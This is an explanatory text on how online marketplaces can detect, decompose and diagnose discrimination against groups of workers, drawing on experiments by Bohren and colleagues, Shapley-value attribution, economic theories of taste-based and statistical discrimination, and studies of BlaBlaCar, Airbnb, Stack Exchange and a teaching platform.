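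The second experiment tested whether the wording of recommendation letters could disadvantage women. Bohren and colleagues gave ChatGPT CVs for jobs in engineering and computing that differed only in having a man's or a woman's name, and had it write the letters. The letters for men were more formal and more positive, and they gave more credit to the candidate's own initiative, much as other researchers had found in letters by people. The researchers then assembled three sets of applications:

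- Set A had men's names and the letters written for men.
- Set B had women's names and the letters written for men, with only names and pronouns changed.
- Set C had women's names and the letters written for women.

The 296 managers, who were recruiting for such jobs, each assessed four candidates. They rated how likely they would be to put each one forward and stated the hourly wage they would expect to pay. They had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real job-seekers.

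Comparing A with C gives total discrimination. The women scored lower by 28.6 per cent of a standard deviation on the likelihood of progressing and by 31.4 per cent on the wage. Comparing A with B gives direct discrimination, which was small and not statistically significant. Comparing B with C gives systemic discrimination, which was 26.6 per cent of a standard deviation for progressing and 42.7 per cent for the wage. The systemic part is 136 per cent of the total wage gap because the direct part has the opposite sign. When the letters were identical, managers offered women slightly more.

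This result helps explain why *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) found no significant gender discrimination in hiring overall, though results varied by occupation. The paper combined 37 American audit studies, which used 243,202 fictitious applications in total. Because those studies gave men and women the same records, they could not have detected a disadvantage in the records themselves.

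The researchers selected letters with known differences and asked ChatGPT for more in the same style, so the experiment shows how such letters affect women's prospects but not how common they are. It also lacks a fourth set, with men's names and women's letters, which would have shown whether managers rate men lower for the same wording. It is also unclear which words hurt women's prospects, since scores for language about ability, leadership and initiative explained almost none of the gap.

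A platform could run both versions. A high-rating mark is simple enough for the constructive version. The platform would vary the mark on a sample of profiles and record the effect on bookings for each group. Written reviews need the experimental version. The platform would collect reviews of group A and group B plumbers after comparable jobs, show customers the two sets under different names, and compare the booking rates.

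#### When later deciders could correct the record

In principle, customers who knew that ratings were unfair to group B could allow for it, and the systemic part would shrink. In an earlier version of their paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) tested this in a laboratory, using different experiments from the published ones. Some participants predicted how many tasks a worker had completed from a signal that the researchers had biased for or against the worker's group. Others made the same prediction from the first participants' assessments. Both sets of participants knew about the bias and that the researchers had assigned the groups at random, and both earned money for accuracy. The first set corrected part of the bias, but the second made no significant correction. People who see a biased assessment second-hand, as customers do when they read a rating, may therefore treat it as if someone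 had already corrected it.

An average can also hide differences between strong and weak workers. In another experiment in the 2024 manuscript, managers saw a worker's test score only if a recruiter had already picked that worker, and recruiters picked men far more often. Among workers with high scores, managers hired men 24 points more often than women, of which 15 points were direct and 9 systemic. Among workers with low scores, the total gap was only 3 points, because a systemic advantage of 4 points for women partly offset a direct penalty of 7. Missing scores hurt people whose scores would have impressed a manager and help those whose scores would not. The same may hold for newcomers, who have few or no reviews, so an investigator should calculate the decomposition separately for strong and weak workers.

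### When causes share a harm

The two-way split leaves only 0.6 points in dispute, but the disagreement is much larger when most of the harm comes from two components acting together. Suppose some customers are biased against group B, both when they book and when they rate, and the site either ranks plumbers by rating or shuffles the list. The gap in hiring rates differs across the four combinations of biased or unbiased customers and ranked or shuffled lists.

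| | Shuffled list | Ranking by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased customers | 0 points | 0 points |
| Biased customers | 2 points | 9 points |

With a shuffled list, group B loses only the bookings that biased customers themselves withhold. With the ranking, those customers' ratings also push group B down the page for everyone else. The firm can measure both columns for its actual customers by shuffling the results of some searches. It cannot replace those customers with unbiased ones, so it would have to simulate the top row.

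The usual "but for" test measures a component's contribution by how much of the harm would disappear without it. Without biased customers, the gap falls from 9 points to 0, so they account for 100 per cent of it. Without the ranking, it falls from 9 to 2, so the ranking accounts for 78 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the shares add up to 178 per cent because 7 of the 9 points need both components, and each calculation counts those 7 in full. Adding each component on its own to the harmless version undercounts instead. It attributes 2 points to the customers and none to the ranking, and leaves 7 unexplained.

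The *Shapley value*, a method from the mathematics of dividing a coalition's gains, avoids both errors. It credits each component with the change made by adding it, averaged over every order in which the components can be added. If customers are added first, they contribute 2 points and the ranking then contributes 7. If the ranking is added first, it contributes 0 and customers then contribute 9. Customers therefore get (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5 points and the ranking gets (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5, which sum to the gap of 9.

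For *n* components, where *v*(*S*) is the harm when only the components in the set *S* are present, the share of component *i* is

share(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The factor with the factorials is the proportion of arrival orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The shares add up to the total, and two components that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares. The averaged decomposition of Bohren and colleagues is a Shapley value too, with unequal treatment and unequal records as its two components.

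Every combination of components needs a value, and each new component doubles the number of combinations. When there are too many to run, *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the collective behaviour of AI agents, estimates the shares from a random sample.

#### What a share means for repair and blame

Removing the ranking would close 7 points of the gap, although its Shapley value is only 3.5. To predict what a repair will achieve, an investigator should use the "but for" figure, and should use the Shapley value only to divide an existing harm without counting any of it twice.

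Each share also depends on how finely the investigator divides the system. Suppose the investigator treats the rating form and the sorting rule as separate components, and the extra 7 points require both. The customers still get their own 2 points, but three components now divide the 7 equally, so the customers' share drops from 5.5 to 4.3, and the form and the rule get 2.3 each. The platform, which controls both, goes from 3.5 points to 4.7 and overtakes the customers, although nobody has behaved differently. A firm could therefore make itself look less responsible by counting its components as one.

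If we divide the customers into 1,000 biased individuals who contribute equally, and the extra gap grows in proportion to their number, each gets 0.0055 points and the ranking keeps its 3.5. The customers still contribute most as a class, but the largest single contribution comes from the ranking rule, which does no harm by itself. This calculation illustrates the problem of many hands but does not solve it.

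The calculation does not depend on what anyone knew, wanted or could have done instead. The share would be the same if the customer had misread the rating form rather than felt contempt. Dividing the 7 points equally is also a convention. One could argue that biased customers should carry all of it, since ranking by fair ratings harms nobody, or that the firm should, since only the firm could see the pattern. These are arguments about fault, which the table of gaps cannot settle. A share can still matter to blame as evidence of causation, and a component whose share is zero in every sensible division is a poor candidate for blame.

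### Proposals to compute responsibility

Two papers from 2026 try to go further and calculate responsibility itself. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value but compare each agent's conduct with the best it could have done to avoid the harm. In their example, two driverless cars approach a junction in snow, neither brakes, and they crash. Had both braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so the probability of a crash would still have been 0.12. Had only the second braked, it would have been 0.6, and had only the first braked, 0.2.

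The Shapley calculation gives the first car 0.64 and the second 0.24. These add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that braking could have removed, and the calculation assigns the unavoidable 0.12 to no one. The first car gets more because its brakes were more likely to work. The score therefore depends on the power to prevent harm, which seems a reasonable part of responsibility. But a driver who did not know about the snow would get the same score as one who did, and Mu and Najib explicitly say that they are not formalising moral responsibility.

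Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, add foresight. Their subject is AI agents that plan and act through tools made by different companies, where harm can come from a combination that no company designed. They argue that developers should keep detailed records of which component did what, and they define each party's responsibility as

responsibility ∝ causal contribution × foreseeability

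A party's "but for" causal contribution is the probability of the harm minus its probability with that party's decisions neutralised. Foreseeability is 1 if a reasonably informed party in that role should have anticipated the harm, and 0 otherwise, so a company cannot lower its score by not looking for possible harms. The parties' scores, plus a remainder for institutions such as regulators, must add up to 1.

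This formula does not always determine how to divide responsibility in the marketplace. If points of the gap stand in for probabilities, the customers contribute 9 and the firm 7. If both could foresee the result and nothing is left over, the customers get 56 per cent of the responsibility and the firm 44. It is more plausible that customers could not foresee what their ratings would do, in which case their score is 0. The firm's score should still be proportional to 7, but the rule does not specify the constant of proportionality. The definition therefore allows the firm to get 100 per cent, or to keep its 44 and leave 56 to the institutions.

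Like replacing one part at a time, the "but for" measure fails when either of two causes is enough to produce the whole gap. Removing either one alone leaves the gap unchanged, so both parties have a contribution of zero. Hu and colleagues include a condition meant to stop anyone from escaping responsibility through complexity, but it covers only parties whose contribution is above zero, so the entire harm would fall to the institutions here. The Shapley value would have split it equally between the two parties.

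The foreseeability term has only two values, so the firm's score could jump from zero to its full amount on the day it learns of the shortfall. The objective standard makes this jump less abrupt, but it requires someone to judge what a competent marketplace should expect.

Hu and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence that software can detect trouble while an agent is still working. Their monitors used the early steps of runs on four benchmarks to predict, much better than chance, which runs would fail. In one test of web navigation, a badly aimed search query had an estimated failure risk of 0.510, and they trace responsibility for it to the developer of the search skill. The prediction justifies a warning, and possibly stopping the run, but it does not establish that the query caused the failure, because a struggling agent may type odd queries after something else has already gone wrong.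 Measuring the query's effect would require rerunning the task with the query corrected.

The final score in their scheme also combines several dimensions of responsibility, such as law, ethics and technical standards, using weights that people must set for each field. Hu and colleagues expect some to object that communities with different values will never agree on the weights, and they reply that recording the weights at least makes the disagreement visible. That is a fair defence of keeping records, but it also implies that anyone who disputes a platform's 44 per cent may be disputing the weights and the judgement about foresight, even if the measurements are accurate.

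## Finding out why users treat groups differently

An audit can show that customers treat equally good plumbers from different groups differently, but it is hard to tell why from the size of the gap. The reasons matter when choosing a remedy, because good reviews may persuade a customer who doubts group B's competence but not one who dislikes the group. Economists offer four explanations: dislike, inference from group averages, self-fulfilling beliefs, and error.

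### Dislike as something people pay for

Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) treated prejudice like any other preference. In this theory, now called *taste-based discrimination*, people have a taste for discrimination if they would pay to keep their distance from a group. *Discrimination, Taste For* applies the idea to consumers and co-workers as well as employers. Suppose a customer would pay up to £10 to avoid group B. If an equally good plumber from group B charges £5 less, the customer still hires from group A and pays the extra £5. If the plumber from group B charges £15 less, the customer hires from group B. Essential Scholars (2023) explains that the law of demand applies to discrimination, so people do less of it when it costs them more.

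An employer who turns away productive workers loses profit. Kenneth Arrow argued that unprejudiced firms should therefore drive prejudiced ones out of business. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes a later reply. If looking for work takes time, the presence of some prejudiced employers makes it less worthwhile for Black workers to keep searching, so they accept lower wages, and even unprejudiced firms can pay them less.

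The marketplace has even less protection against prejudice, because its customers do not compete with each other for survival. A householder who pays £5 too much for a plumber does not go bankrupt. Rating is free, so a customer whose dislike is too weak to affect whom he hires might still withhold a star.

### Inference from a group average

People can also treat groups differently without disliking anyone, because they cannot observe quality directly. Economists call this *statistical discrimination* and trace it to Arrow and to Phelps's *The statistical theory of racism and sexism* (1972).

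Suppose a customer scores repairs out of 100. She believes that group A's repairs average 70 and group B's average 60. She cannot see inside the wall, so she judges a repair by how it looks, and this one looks like an 80. Since looks are an imperfect guide, a sensible estimate lies between the signal and the group average:

estimate = *w* × signal + (1 − *w*) × group average

The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the reliability of the signal. If *w* is 0.5, she scores the repair 75 when a group A plumber did it and 70 when a group B plumber did. If she can judge repairs better, so that *w* is 0.8, the scores are 78 and 76. If the signal were perfect, *w* would be 1 and the two scores would be equal.

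If the averages are correct, her errors cancel out across each group, and she could not predict better from the same information. But her predictions still disadvantage good plumbers in group B. One whose repairs deserve 80 will typically get 70, while an equally good plumber in group A will typically get 75.

Users can treat groups differently even when the groups' averages are the same. Phelps also considered measures of ability that are less reliable for a minority. Suppose both groups average 70, but *w* is 0.5 for group A and 0.25 for group B. A repair that looks like an 80 then scores 75 for group A and 72.5 for group B, while one that looks like a 60 scores 65 and 67.5. This hurts group B's best plumbers and helps its worst, so an investigator who compares only group averages would find no difference.

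### Beliefs that make themselves true

Arrow's version of the theory explains how an accurate belief about a group can cause the difference it describes. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) develops the idea in a model of employers who decide which workers to promote. The idea can also be shown with plumbers and a little arithmetic.

Suppose the marketplace also offers demanding jobs, worth £10,000 a year to any plumber who gets them. Only trained plumbers can do these jobs well. Training costs some plumbers more than others, and in both groups the costs are spread evenly between nothing and £10,000. Customers cannot see who has trained, only whether a plumber's profile looks good, unclear or bad. Trained plumbers have a good profile 30 per cent of the time and an unclear one 70 per cent of the time. Untrained plumbers have an unclear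 profile 40 per cent of the time and a bad one 60 per cent of the time. Customers hire anyone who is at least 60 per cent likely to be trained.

If customers accept unclear profiles from group A, training raises a plumber's chance of getting the work from 40 to 100 per cent. This increase is worth £6,000, so 60 per cent of the group train. An unclear profile then belongs to a trained plumber 72 per cent of the time, so customers are right to accept it.

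If customers reject unclear profiles from group B, training raises a plumber's chance of being hired only from 0 to 30 per cent. Training is then worth £3,000, and 30 per cent of the group train. Only 43 per cent of the group's unclear profiles belong to trained plumbers, so customers are right to reject them too.

Both beliefs are accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude that group B had less talent, because the groups began with the same abilities and the same costs. One customer could not improve matters by being more generous, since plumbers decide whether to train based on how customers in general behave. Coate and Loury point out that the discriminatory outcome is worse for employers as well as workers, because employers face a less qualified pool.

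### Beliefs that are simply wrong

The customer who believes that group B averages 60 may be mistaken, as she is in the marketplace, where both groups do equally good work. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) describes two sources of such errors. People may exaggerate a real difference, as when someone hears that Florida has more old people than other states and concludes that most Floridians are old. Or they may lack information. An error can last a long time if people never hire from the group they underestimate, because they never see the evidence that would correct it.

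Economists have rarely tested whether discrimination rests on inaccurate beliefs about groups. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018. Forty-nine tested whether discrimination came from taste or statistical inference, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

Their own experiment shows why this matters. They recruited 589 people in the United States and India to answer 50 maths questions, and another 577 to act as employers. Each employer saw the profiles of 20 workers and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. Employers earned one cent for every correct answer by a worker they hired, so wages and scores can be compared directly.

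| | Indian workers compared with American | Men compared with women |
|---|---|---|
| Wage offered (cents) | +2.14 | +1.05 |
| Actual score (correct answers) | −0.65 | +3.32 |
| Score that employers expected | +2.72 | +1.89 |

Employers paid Americans less than Indians for work that was at least as good. The third row shows that they wrongly expected Indian workers to do better, and that error accounts for the whole difference in pay. Employers also underestimated men's lead in scores, which was much larger than men's lead in pay. Without the third row, the results would suggest that employers disliked Americans and were prejudiced against men.

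The researchers then told employers the true averages and asked for more wage offers. On the simplest estimate, the premium for Indian workers fell by half, from 2.14 to 1.07 cents, but the gap between men and women grew from 1.05 to about 1.7 cents. Correcting a belief can widen a gap if the true difference is larger than people thought. Researchers have also estimated how inaccurate beliefs are among passengers on the ride-sharing platform BlaBlaCar.

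### Why one gap fits every explanation

Suppose an audit finds that customers score group B's repairs 5 points lower than identical-looking repairs by group A. A pure dislike worth 5 points would produce this gap. If *w* is 0.5, so would a belief that group B's average is 10 points lower, whether that belief is accurate, mistaken or self-fulfilling. A believed difference of 4 points combined with a dislike worth 3 would also produce it. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues call the set of all combinations that produce the same gap an *isodiscrimination curve*. An audit with matched profiles can identify the curve, but not which combination on it explains the customers' scores.

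If the groups do equally good work and users still treat them differently, the investigator can rule out accurate beliefs about average quality as the cause. This applies to the marketplace, where the firm can use return visits to measure quality. But dislike or mistaken beliefs could still explain the difference.

One way to separate beliefs from dislike is to ask customers what they believe, ideally with a reward for accuracy, and compare the answers with their behaviour. Another is to vary how much customers know. In the example above, raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts a gap due to beliefs from 5 points to 2, while a gap due to dislike stays at 5 and the mixed gap falls to 3.8. A platform could do this by showing some customers one review of a plumber and others five. The added information has to be the same kind as customers already see, because they might trust a new kind, such as a certificate,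 more for one group than for the other. This method can measure how much of a gap comes from dislike, but not whether the beliefs behind the rest are accurate.

### How the gap should change as evaluations accumulate

*The Dynamics of Discrimination* (Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg, 2019) proposed a test that follows the gap in treatment between groups over time. The test relies on the fact that the same rating can mean different things for different groups.

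With *w* at 0.5, the customer who expects 70 from group A and 60 from group B gives a group A plumber a 75 if his repair looks like an 80 to her. A group B plumber needs a repair that looks like a 90 to get the same rating. A later customer who knows this will see a 75 as a better sign for a group B plumber than for a group A plumber.

How much better depends on how much one repair reveals about a plumber's ability. Suppose ability varies within each group with a variance of 100, luck on the day adds 100, and errors in judging a repair by its looks add 200. Then one repair has a weight of 100/400, or 0.25, in estimating the plumber's ability. If the later customer has the same beliefs as the first, she estimates the group A plumber's ability at 70 + 0.25 × 10 = 72.5 and the group B plumber's at 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 67.5. The difference she believes in has halved, from 10 points to 5, and she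 would score two identical-looking repairs by these plumbers 2.7 points apart.

Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg prove that when all evaluators share the same beliefs and know it, the gap in how they rate people from different groups with the same history shrinks but never reverses. This holds even if the shared belief is wrong, so a gap that shrinks without reversing is not evidence that the beliefs are accurate.

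A reversal requires evaluators who disagree. Suppose a later customer thinks that both groups average 70 but is sure that the first customer was biased. She works out that the group B plumber's repair must have looked like a 90, and puts his ability at 75, compared with 72.5 for the group A plumber with the same rating, so she favours group B. The two customers disagree about group B's average, so at least one of them is wrong, which is why a reversal is evidence of biased beliefs. Other customers may still favour group A, so the average evaluation may not reverse. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg show that it can if few evaluators hold the biased belief and either the earlier evaluation was low or the new work looks very good.

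A constant dislike that everyone shares cannot produce a reversal. But if only some customers dislike group B and others know it, the others might rate group B's plumbers higher in the same way. To rule this out, Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg also compared work that is hard to judge with work that is easy to judge. Beliefs about a group should matter less when quality is easy to judge, but dislike should matter just as much.

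### The experiment on Mathematics Stack Exchange

They ran both tests on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a website where users post maths questions and answers and vote on each other's posts. The votes add up to a reputation score, which appears beside the username. An upvote on a question adds five points and a downvote subtracts two.

The researchers wrote 280 original questions and assigned them at random to 280 accounts, half with male and half with female usernames. Half of the accounts were new. Research assistants had built the others up to at least 100 points, which put them in the site's top quarter. The researchers then reassigned the usernames on these established accounts at random, so that 35 histories earned under male names now appeared under female names and 35 went the other way. Without this step, the women's reputations might have reflected better work than the men's. The researchers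 also posted answers to other users' questions from 140 more new accounts. The quality of an answer is less a matter of opinion than the quality of a question, because voters can judge whether the answer is correct.

After seven days, the posts had earned these average numbers of points:

| | Female username | Male username |
|---|---|---|
| Question, new account | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Question, established account | 7.0 | 3.9 |
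| Answer, new account | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Questions under women's names earned 2.9 points fewer than those under men's on new accounts, but 3.2 points more on established accounts. On new accounts, 56 per cent of questions under women's names and 73 per cent of those under men's received at least one upvote, compared with 65 and 42 per cent on established accounts. For answers, the difference between men's and women's names was not statistically significant.

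The lack of a gap for answers is evidence against a dislike of women, and the reversal is evidence against accurate beliefs shared by everyone. The remaining explanation is that some voters hold mistaken beliefs about women and others are aware of those beliefs. The forum's wider records from 315,792 users show broadly the same pattern, and they give little support to two rival explanations for the reversal. One is that weaker women leave the site sooner than weaker men, so the women who stay are unusually good. However, women and men with similar records were equally likely to post again. The other is that ability varies more in one group, but the spread of points on first answers was similar for women and men.

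The sizes of the gaps are much less certain than the pattern. Each group of questions had only about 70 posts, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap on new accounts runs from about 0.3 to 5.5 points. The experiment covers one forum and one characteristic. The model also assumes that voters' taste for or against a group doesn't depend on what its members have achieved. Voters who resent women as beginners but enjoy rewarding successful ones would produce a reversal without any mistaken belief, though they should also have marked down beginner women's answers.

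The reversal does not make up for the early penalty. A woman with a good reputation has usually had to do better work than a man to earn it, and Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg argue that she should receive an even higher evaluation than she does. Some able women may never earn that reputation. A platform that finds its established group B plumbers doing well should therefore still check what happens to newcomers.

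#### Running the test on the marketplace

The marketplace can hide names and photographs in a random sample of searches, though it cannot put false names on real plumbers. Comparing bookings from these searches with bookings from ordinary ones, separately for plumbers with no reviews, ten and fifty, shows how customers' treatment of group B changes as they have more reviews to judge by. Comparing only the bookings of established plumbers would be misleading, because those who did badly have already left.

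For ratings, the firm could ask one question with a plain answer, such as whether the leak stopped, and another about the general quality of the work. If group B scores lower only on general quality, beliefs are the more likely cause. However, prejudiced customers may also lower only the general rating, because marking down a successful repair would look bad. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg thought this unlikely on the forum, where votes are anonymous and most of the discrimination consisted of not voting. It is a bigger concern on a marketplace that publishes customers' names beside their ratings.

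### From diagnosis to remedy

Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and each remedy can fail in its own way.

| Diagnosis | Evidence for it | Remedy | How the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | The gap remains when customers know more about the individual | Give customers less discretion, or make group less visible | Customers guess the group from other details |
| Inaccurate beliefs | Stated beliefs differ from measured quality, and correcting them changes behaviour | Give accurate information about the groups' work | The true difference is larger than people thought, or the measure of quality is itself biased |
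| Accurate averages | Stated beliefs match measured quality, and the gap shrinks with evidence about the individual | Provide better evidence about each person's work | The new evidence is less reliable for one group |
| Self-fulfilling beliefs | The groups start out alike, but one invests less because it expects rejection | Guarantee early chances | The guarantee removes the reason to invest |

The risk in the last row is that guaranteeing early chances can leave group B with less reason to train than group A. Suppose the platform requires customers to give group B the demanding jobs as often as group A, whose plumbers get them 76 per cent of the time. If group B is a small minority, customers lose least by accepting its unclear profiles and some of its bad ones. Untrained group B plumbers then have a good chance of getting the work, so they gain less from training. In the example, the share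 of group B who train rises only from 30 per cent to 40, still well below group A's 60. Customers are still right to expect fewer trained plumbers in group B, and when the rule ends they reject its unclear profiles again. Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing" equilibrium.

They show that paying workers who win good jobs is generally safer than paying or forcing employers to choose them, because the payment makes training more valuable whatever standard employers set. If group B plumbers received a bonus of £6,000 a year for getting the demanding work, 48 per cent of them would train. That is enough for customers to accept unclear profiles, and the platform could then phase out the bonus. But if customers never hire anyone from group B, no bonus will help, because nobody expects to earn it. In that case the platform has to guarantee some first jobs, and should base later work on how those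 jobs turn out.

Laboratory evidence is more encouraging than the theory. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) easily reproduced the good outcome but not the patronizing one, because participants invested more than the model predicts. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) tested subsidies for firms that hired from the disadvantaged group, and subsidies of different sizes and durations all practically eliminated discrimination. Neither experiment involved real careers, in which training takes years and people may give up before the policy reaches them.

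### What the diagnosis leaves uncertain

Most real gaps probably have several causes. Some customers may dislike group B while others underestimate it, and the mix may differ between booking and rating. Bertrand and Duflo's *Field Experiments on Discrimination* points out that people who have never worked with a group may be ignorant of its quality and see hiring from it as risky, which can look like distaste. People who dislike a group can also form beliefs that justify the dislike. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues suggest using information to tell these beliefs from honest mistakes, since someone who is merely mistaken should respond to it and someone who is rationalising probably won't. But a person who ignores the information may distrust whoever supplied it. Some preferences aren't hostile. For example, an employer who pays two groups equally despite a difference in output may care about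 fairness.

Knowing why users treat groups differently does not settle who is to blame. Economists sometimes call accurate statistical discrimination "efficient", and Onuchic warns that a cynical reader could take the word as a justification. According to Quartz, the economist William Spriggs cited the concept itself as an example of racism in economic theory. Accuracy is a weak excuse. The good plumber from group B still loses work because of the group's average, which may be low only because customers expected it to be. A mistaken belief may be innocent, or it may be careless if the facts were easy to find. Customers' motives also do not change what the platform can foresee once it has measured the gap.

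## Predicting whether a reputation system will shrink or widen a gap

If customers treat group B worse because of what they believe about it, honest reviews should weaken that belief, and a reputation system might close the gap on its own. This seems to happen on some platforms, but on others the gap grows month by month, even though both groups get excellent reviews. Two large studies, one of each kind of platform, help explain the difference.

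### A gap that fades on BlaBlaCar

BlaBlaCar, a service especially popular in France, lets people driving between cities sell their spare seats. The average trip is about 400 kilometres, so passengers may care who is driving. They see each driver's name, photograph, average rating and price before they book. For their 2026 study, *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, Lambin and Palikot collected 557,031 observations of listings between July 2017 and March 2019. They classified drivers as belonging to a minority if they had an Arabic or African name or if facial-recognition software identified them as African. They compared these drivers with others of similar age, seniority, car value, price and trip length.

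| Reviews so far | Seats sold by minority drivers | Revenue of minority drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 9.6% lower | 11.6% lower |
| 6–15 | 8.3% lower | 8.2% lower |
| More than 15 | 1.7% lower | 3.3% lower |

After about twenty reviews the difference is small and no longer statistically significant. Minority newcomers did not leave the site at a higher rate than others, which suggests that the gap did not shrink because unsuccessful minority drivers gave up. The true gaps may be somewhat larger than the table shows, because full cars disappeared from the site before the researchers could record them.

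Drivers with many reviews may differ from newcomers in other ways, so this comparison does not prove that reviews closed the gap. Lambin and Palikot therefore used the French rail strike of 2018 as a natural experiment. From April to June, railway workers struck on two days out of every five, and stranded travellers turned to BlaBlaCar. Drivers who travelled on a strike day filled about 50 per cent more seats, so they collected reviews faster. Most of them had presumably planned their trips for reasons unrelated to the strike, and the share of minority drivers was almost the same on strike days (14.7 per cent) as on other days (14.8 per cent).

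The researchers compared revenue before and after the strike for drivers who had travelled on at least one strike day and drivers who had travelled only on other days. Among drivers with 15 reviews or fewer, a strike-day trip raised later revenue by €2.86 per trip for minority drivers and €1.78 for others. It had no detectable effect for drivers with more reviews. This is good evidence that early reviews help newcomers. The evidence that they help minority newcomers more is weaker, because a difference as large as €1.08 would arise by chance nearly one time in ten if the true effects were equal. These estimates are for the effect of driving during the strike, not of each additional review.

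#### What passengers believed

Lambin and Palikot estimate that passengers expected a minority driver without reviews to deliver a trip worth 3.06 on the five-point scale. After their first rides these drivers received an average of 4.92. The researchers did not ask passengers for the first figure but inferred it from their choices, in three steps:

1. They estimated how much a minority name or face reduced a newcomer's appeal. The answer was 0.145 on the model's scale of appeal.
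2. They estimated how much one additional point in a driver's average rating increased appeal. The answer was 0.088, so being from a minority cost a newcomer as much as losing 0.145/0.088 = 1.65 points.
3. They subtracted 1.65 from 4.71, the rating that they assumed passengers expected from other newcomers.

The result depends heavily on the second step. If passengers pay little attention to small differences in ratings, the divisor is small and the belief looks very pessimistic. A second estimate, which uses fuel prices to help isolate the effect of price, gives 0.140/0.108, or about 1.3 points, and so an expected rating of about 3.4. The method also assumes that passengers judge non-minority drivers correctly, and that any penalty remaining after twenty reviews is zero. A dislike that fades once passengers see that others had a pleasant trip would look the same as a mistaken belief. The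 size of the passengers' error is therefore uncertain, but its direction seems fairly secure.

#### What drivers paid to correct it

Minority drivers bore much of the burden of changing these beliefs. In the estimated model, they started with prices 7.2 per cent below the level that would have maximised their immediate profit, compared with 4.7 per cent for other newcomers. A typical minority driver therefore charged about €32.20 instead of €34.70. They also put in 22 per cent more effort, which the researchers infer from how far drivers' early ratings exceeded their later ones. In the data, 76 per cent of drivers' first reviews had five stars, compared with about 60 per cent after twenty reviews.

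Lambin and Palikot then calculated a newcomer's expected profit over a whole career on the site, which was €281 for a non-minority driver and €248 for a minority driver. The €33 gap is 11.6 per cent, the same percentage as the revenue gap in the table, but the two gaps measure different things. In their simulations, the profit gap would have been €17 if passengers had begun with correct beliefs and €49 if reviews had never corrected the bias against the group. Reviews therefore recovered about half of the €32 that mistaken beliefs could have cost a minority driver.

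Some of the remaining €17 could be due to discrimination, although in the model it reflects a real difference in quality. The model's basis for this is that experienced minority drivers had an average rating of 4.10 and others 4.21. Passengers who rated minority drivers slightly unfairly would produce the same difference, and the study has no measure of quality apart from what passengers wrote.

### What a single review did on Airbnb

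Field experiments on Airbnb have tested the other side of the market, where hosts choose guests. Edelman, Luca and Svirsky sent hosts requests from invented guests with different names. As Vedanam, Penman and Nesterak report in *#AirbnbWhileBlack*, hosts were 16 per cent less likely to accept guests with names that sounded African-American, even when they then failed to find anyone else. Lambin and Palikot report that Cui, Li and Zhang found an acceptance rate 19 percentage points lower for African-American-sounding names among guests without reviews, but a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero among guests with a single positive review. Laouénan and Rathelot found that the gap between hosts from different ethnic groups also shrank as the hosts accumulated reviews.

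These results support the BlaBlaCar study. The Airbnb experiment with reviews is more direct because the researchers controlled which guests had one, but it therefore leaves out how guests get their first review. The researchers supplied it for invented guests, whereas a real guest has to persuade a host first, and the 19-point disadvantage applies at that point. Reviews may work very well for people who have them and still leave many people without any.

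### A gap that grows on a teaching platform

The gap in bookings between African-American and White teachers on an online teaching platform widened after they joined. Zhang, Cao and colleagues followed about 3,500 new teachers through their first twelve weeks for *Evolution of Discrimination on Online Platforms*. In the first week, African-American teachers received 30.2 per cent fewer bookings than White teachers with similar pay, experience, education and interview scores, a difference of about 0.11 bookings a day. By the twelfth week the gap had grown by 1.09 bookings a day, an increase of 1,007 per cent.

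The researchers compared each teacher's bookings in the later weeks with those in the same teacher's first week, so that fixed differences between teachers would not affect the result. The table shows how much the daily gap had grown since that week. Small differences in the totals come from rounding.

| Week | From new students | From repeat students | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
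| 4 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 1.09 |

New students accounted for most of the growth in the gap at first, but by the twelfth week repeat students accounted for about three quarters of it. African-American teachers were 3.7 percentage points less likely than White teachers to get a second booking from a student after the first class, and 6.9 points less likely to get another after the second. After three or more classes, the difference was about 1 point and not statistically significant. None of these differences in rebooking rates grew over the twelve weeks. The gap in the number of repeat bookings widened mainly because African-American teachers had fewer students who could come back.

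The ratings did little to help. Students rated only 23 per cent of completed classes, and gave five stars to 99.1 per cent of the rated classes taught by White teachers and 98.6 per cent of those taught by African-American teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, because the ratings were almost identical, students judged reputation by the number of classes taught, which appears on each teacher's profile. That number grows with demand, so a teacher whom students avoided in the first week looks less experienced in the second.

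The figure of 1,007 per cent sounds more dramatic than it is, because the first-week gap was tiny and everyone's bookings were rising. In the study's comparison of women and men, women received 0.078 fewer bookings a day in the first week and 0.343 fewer on average over twelve weeks, so the gap more than quadrupled. As a share of typical bookings, however, it rose only from 17.7 to 26.2 per cent. The racial gap also widened when the researchers used logarithms, which reflect proportional differences better, so the choice of unit affects how much the gap widened but not whether it did.

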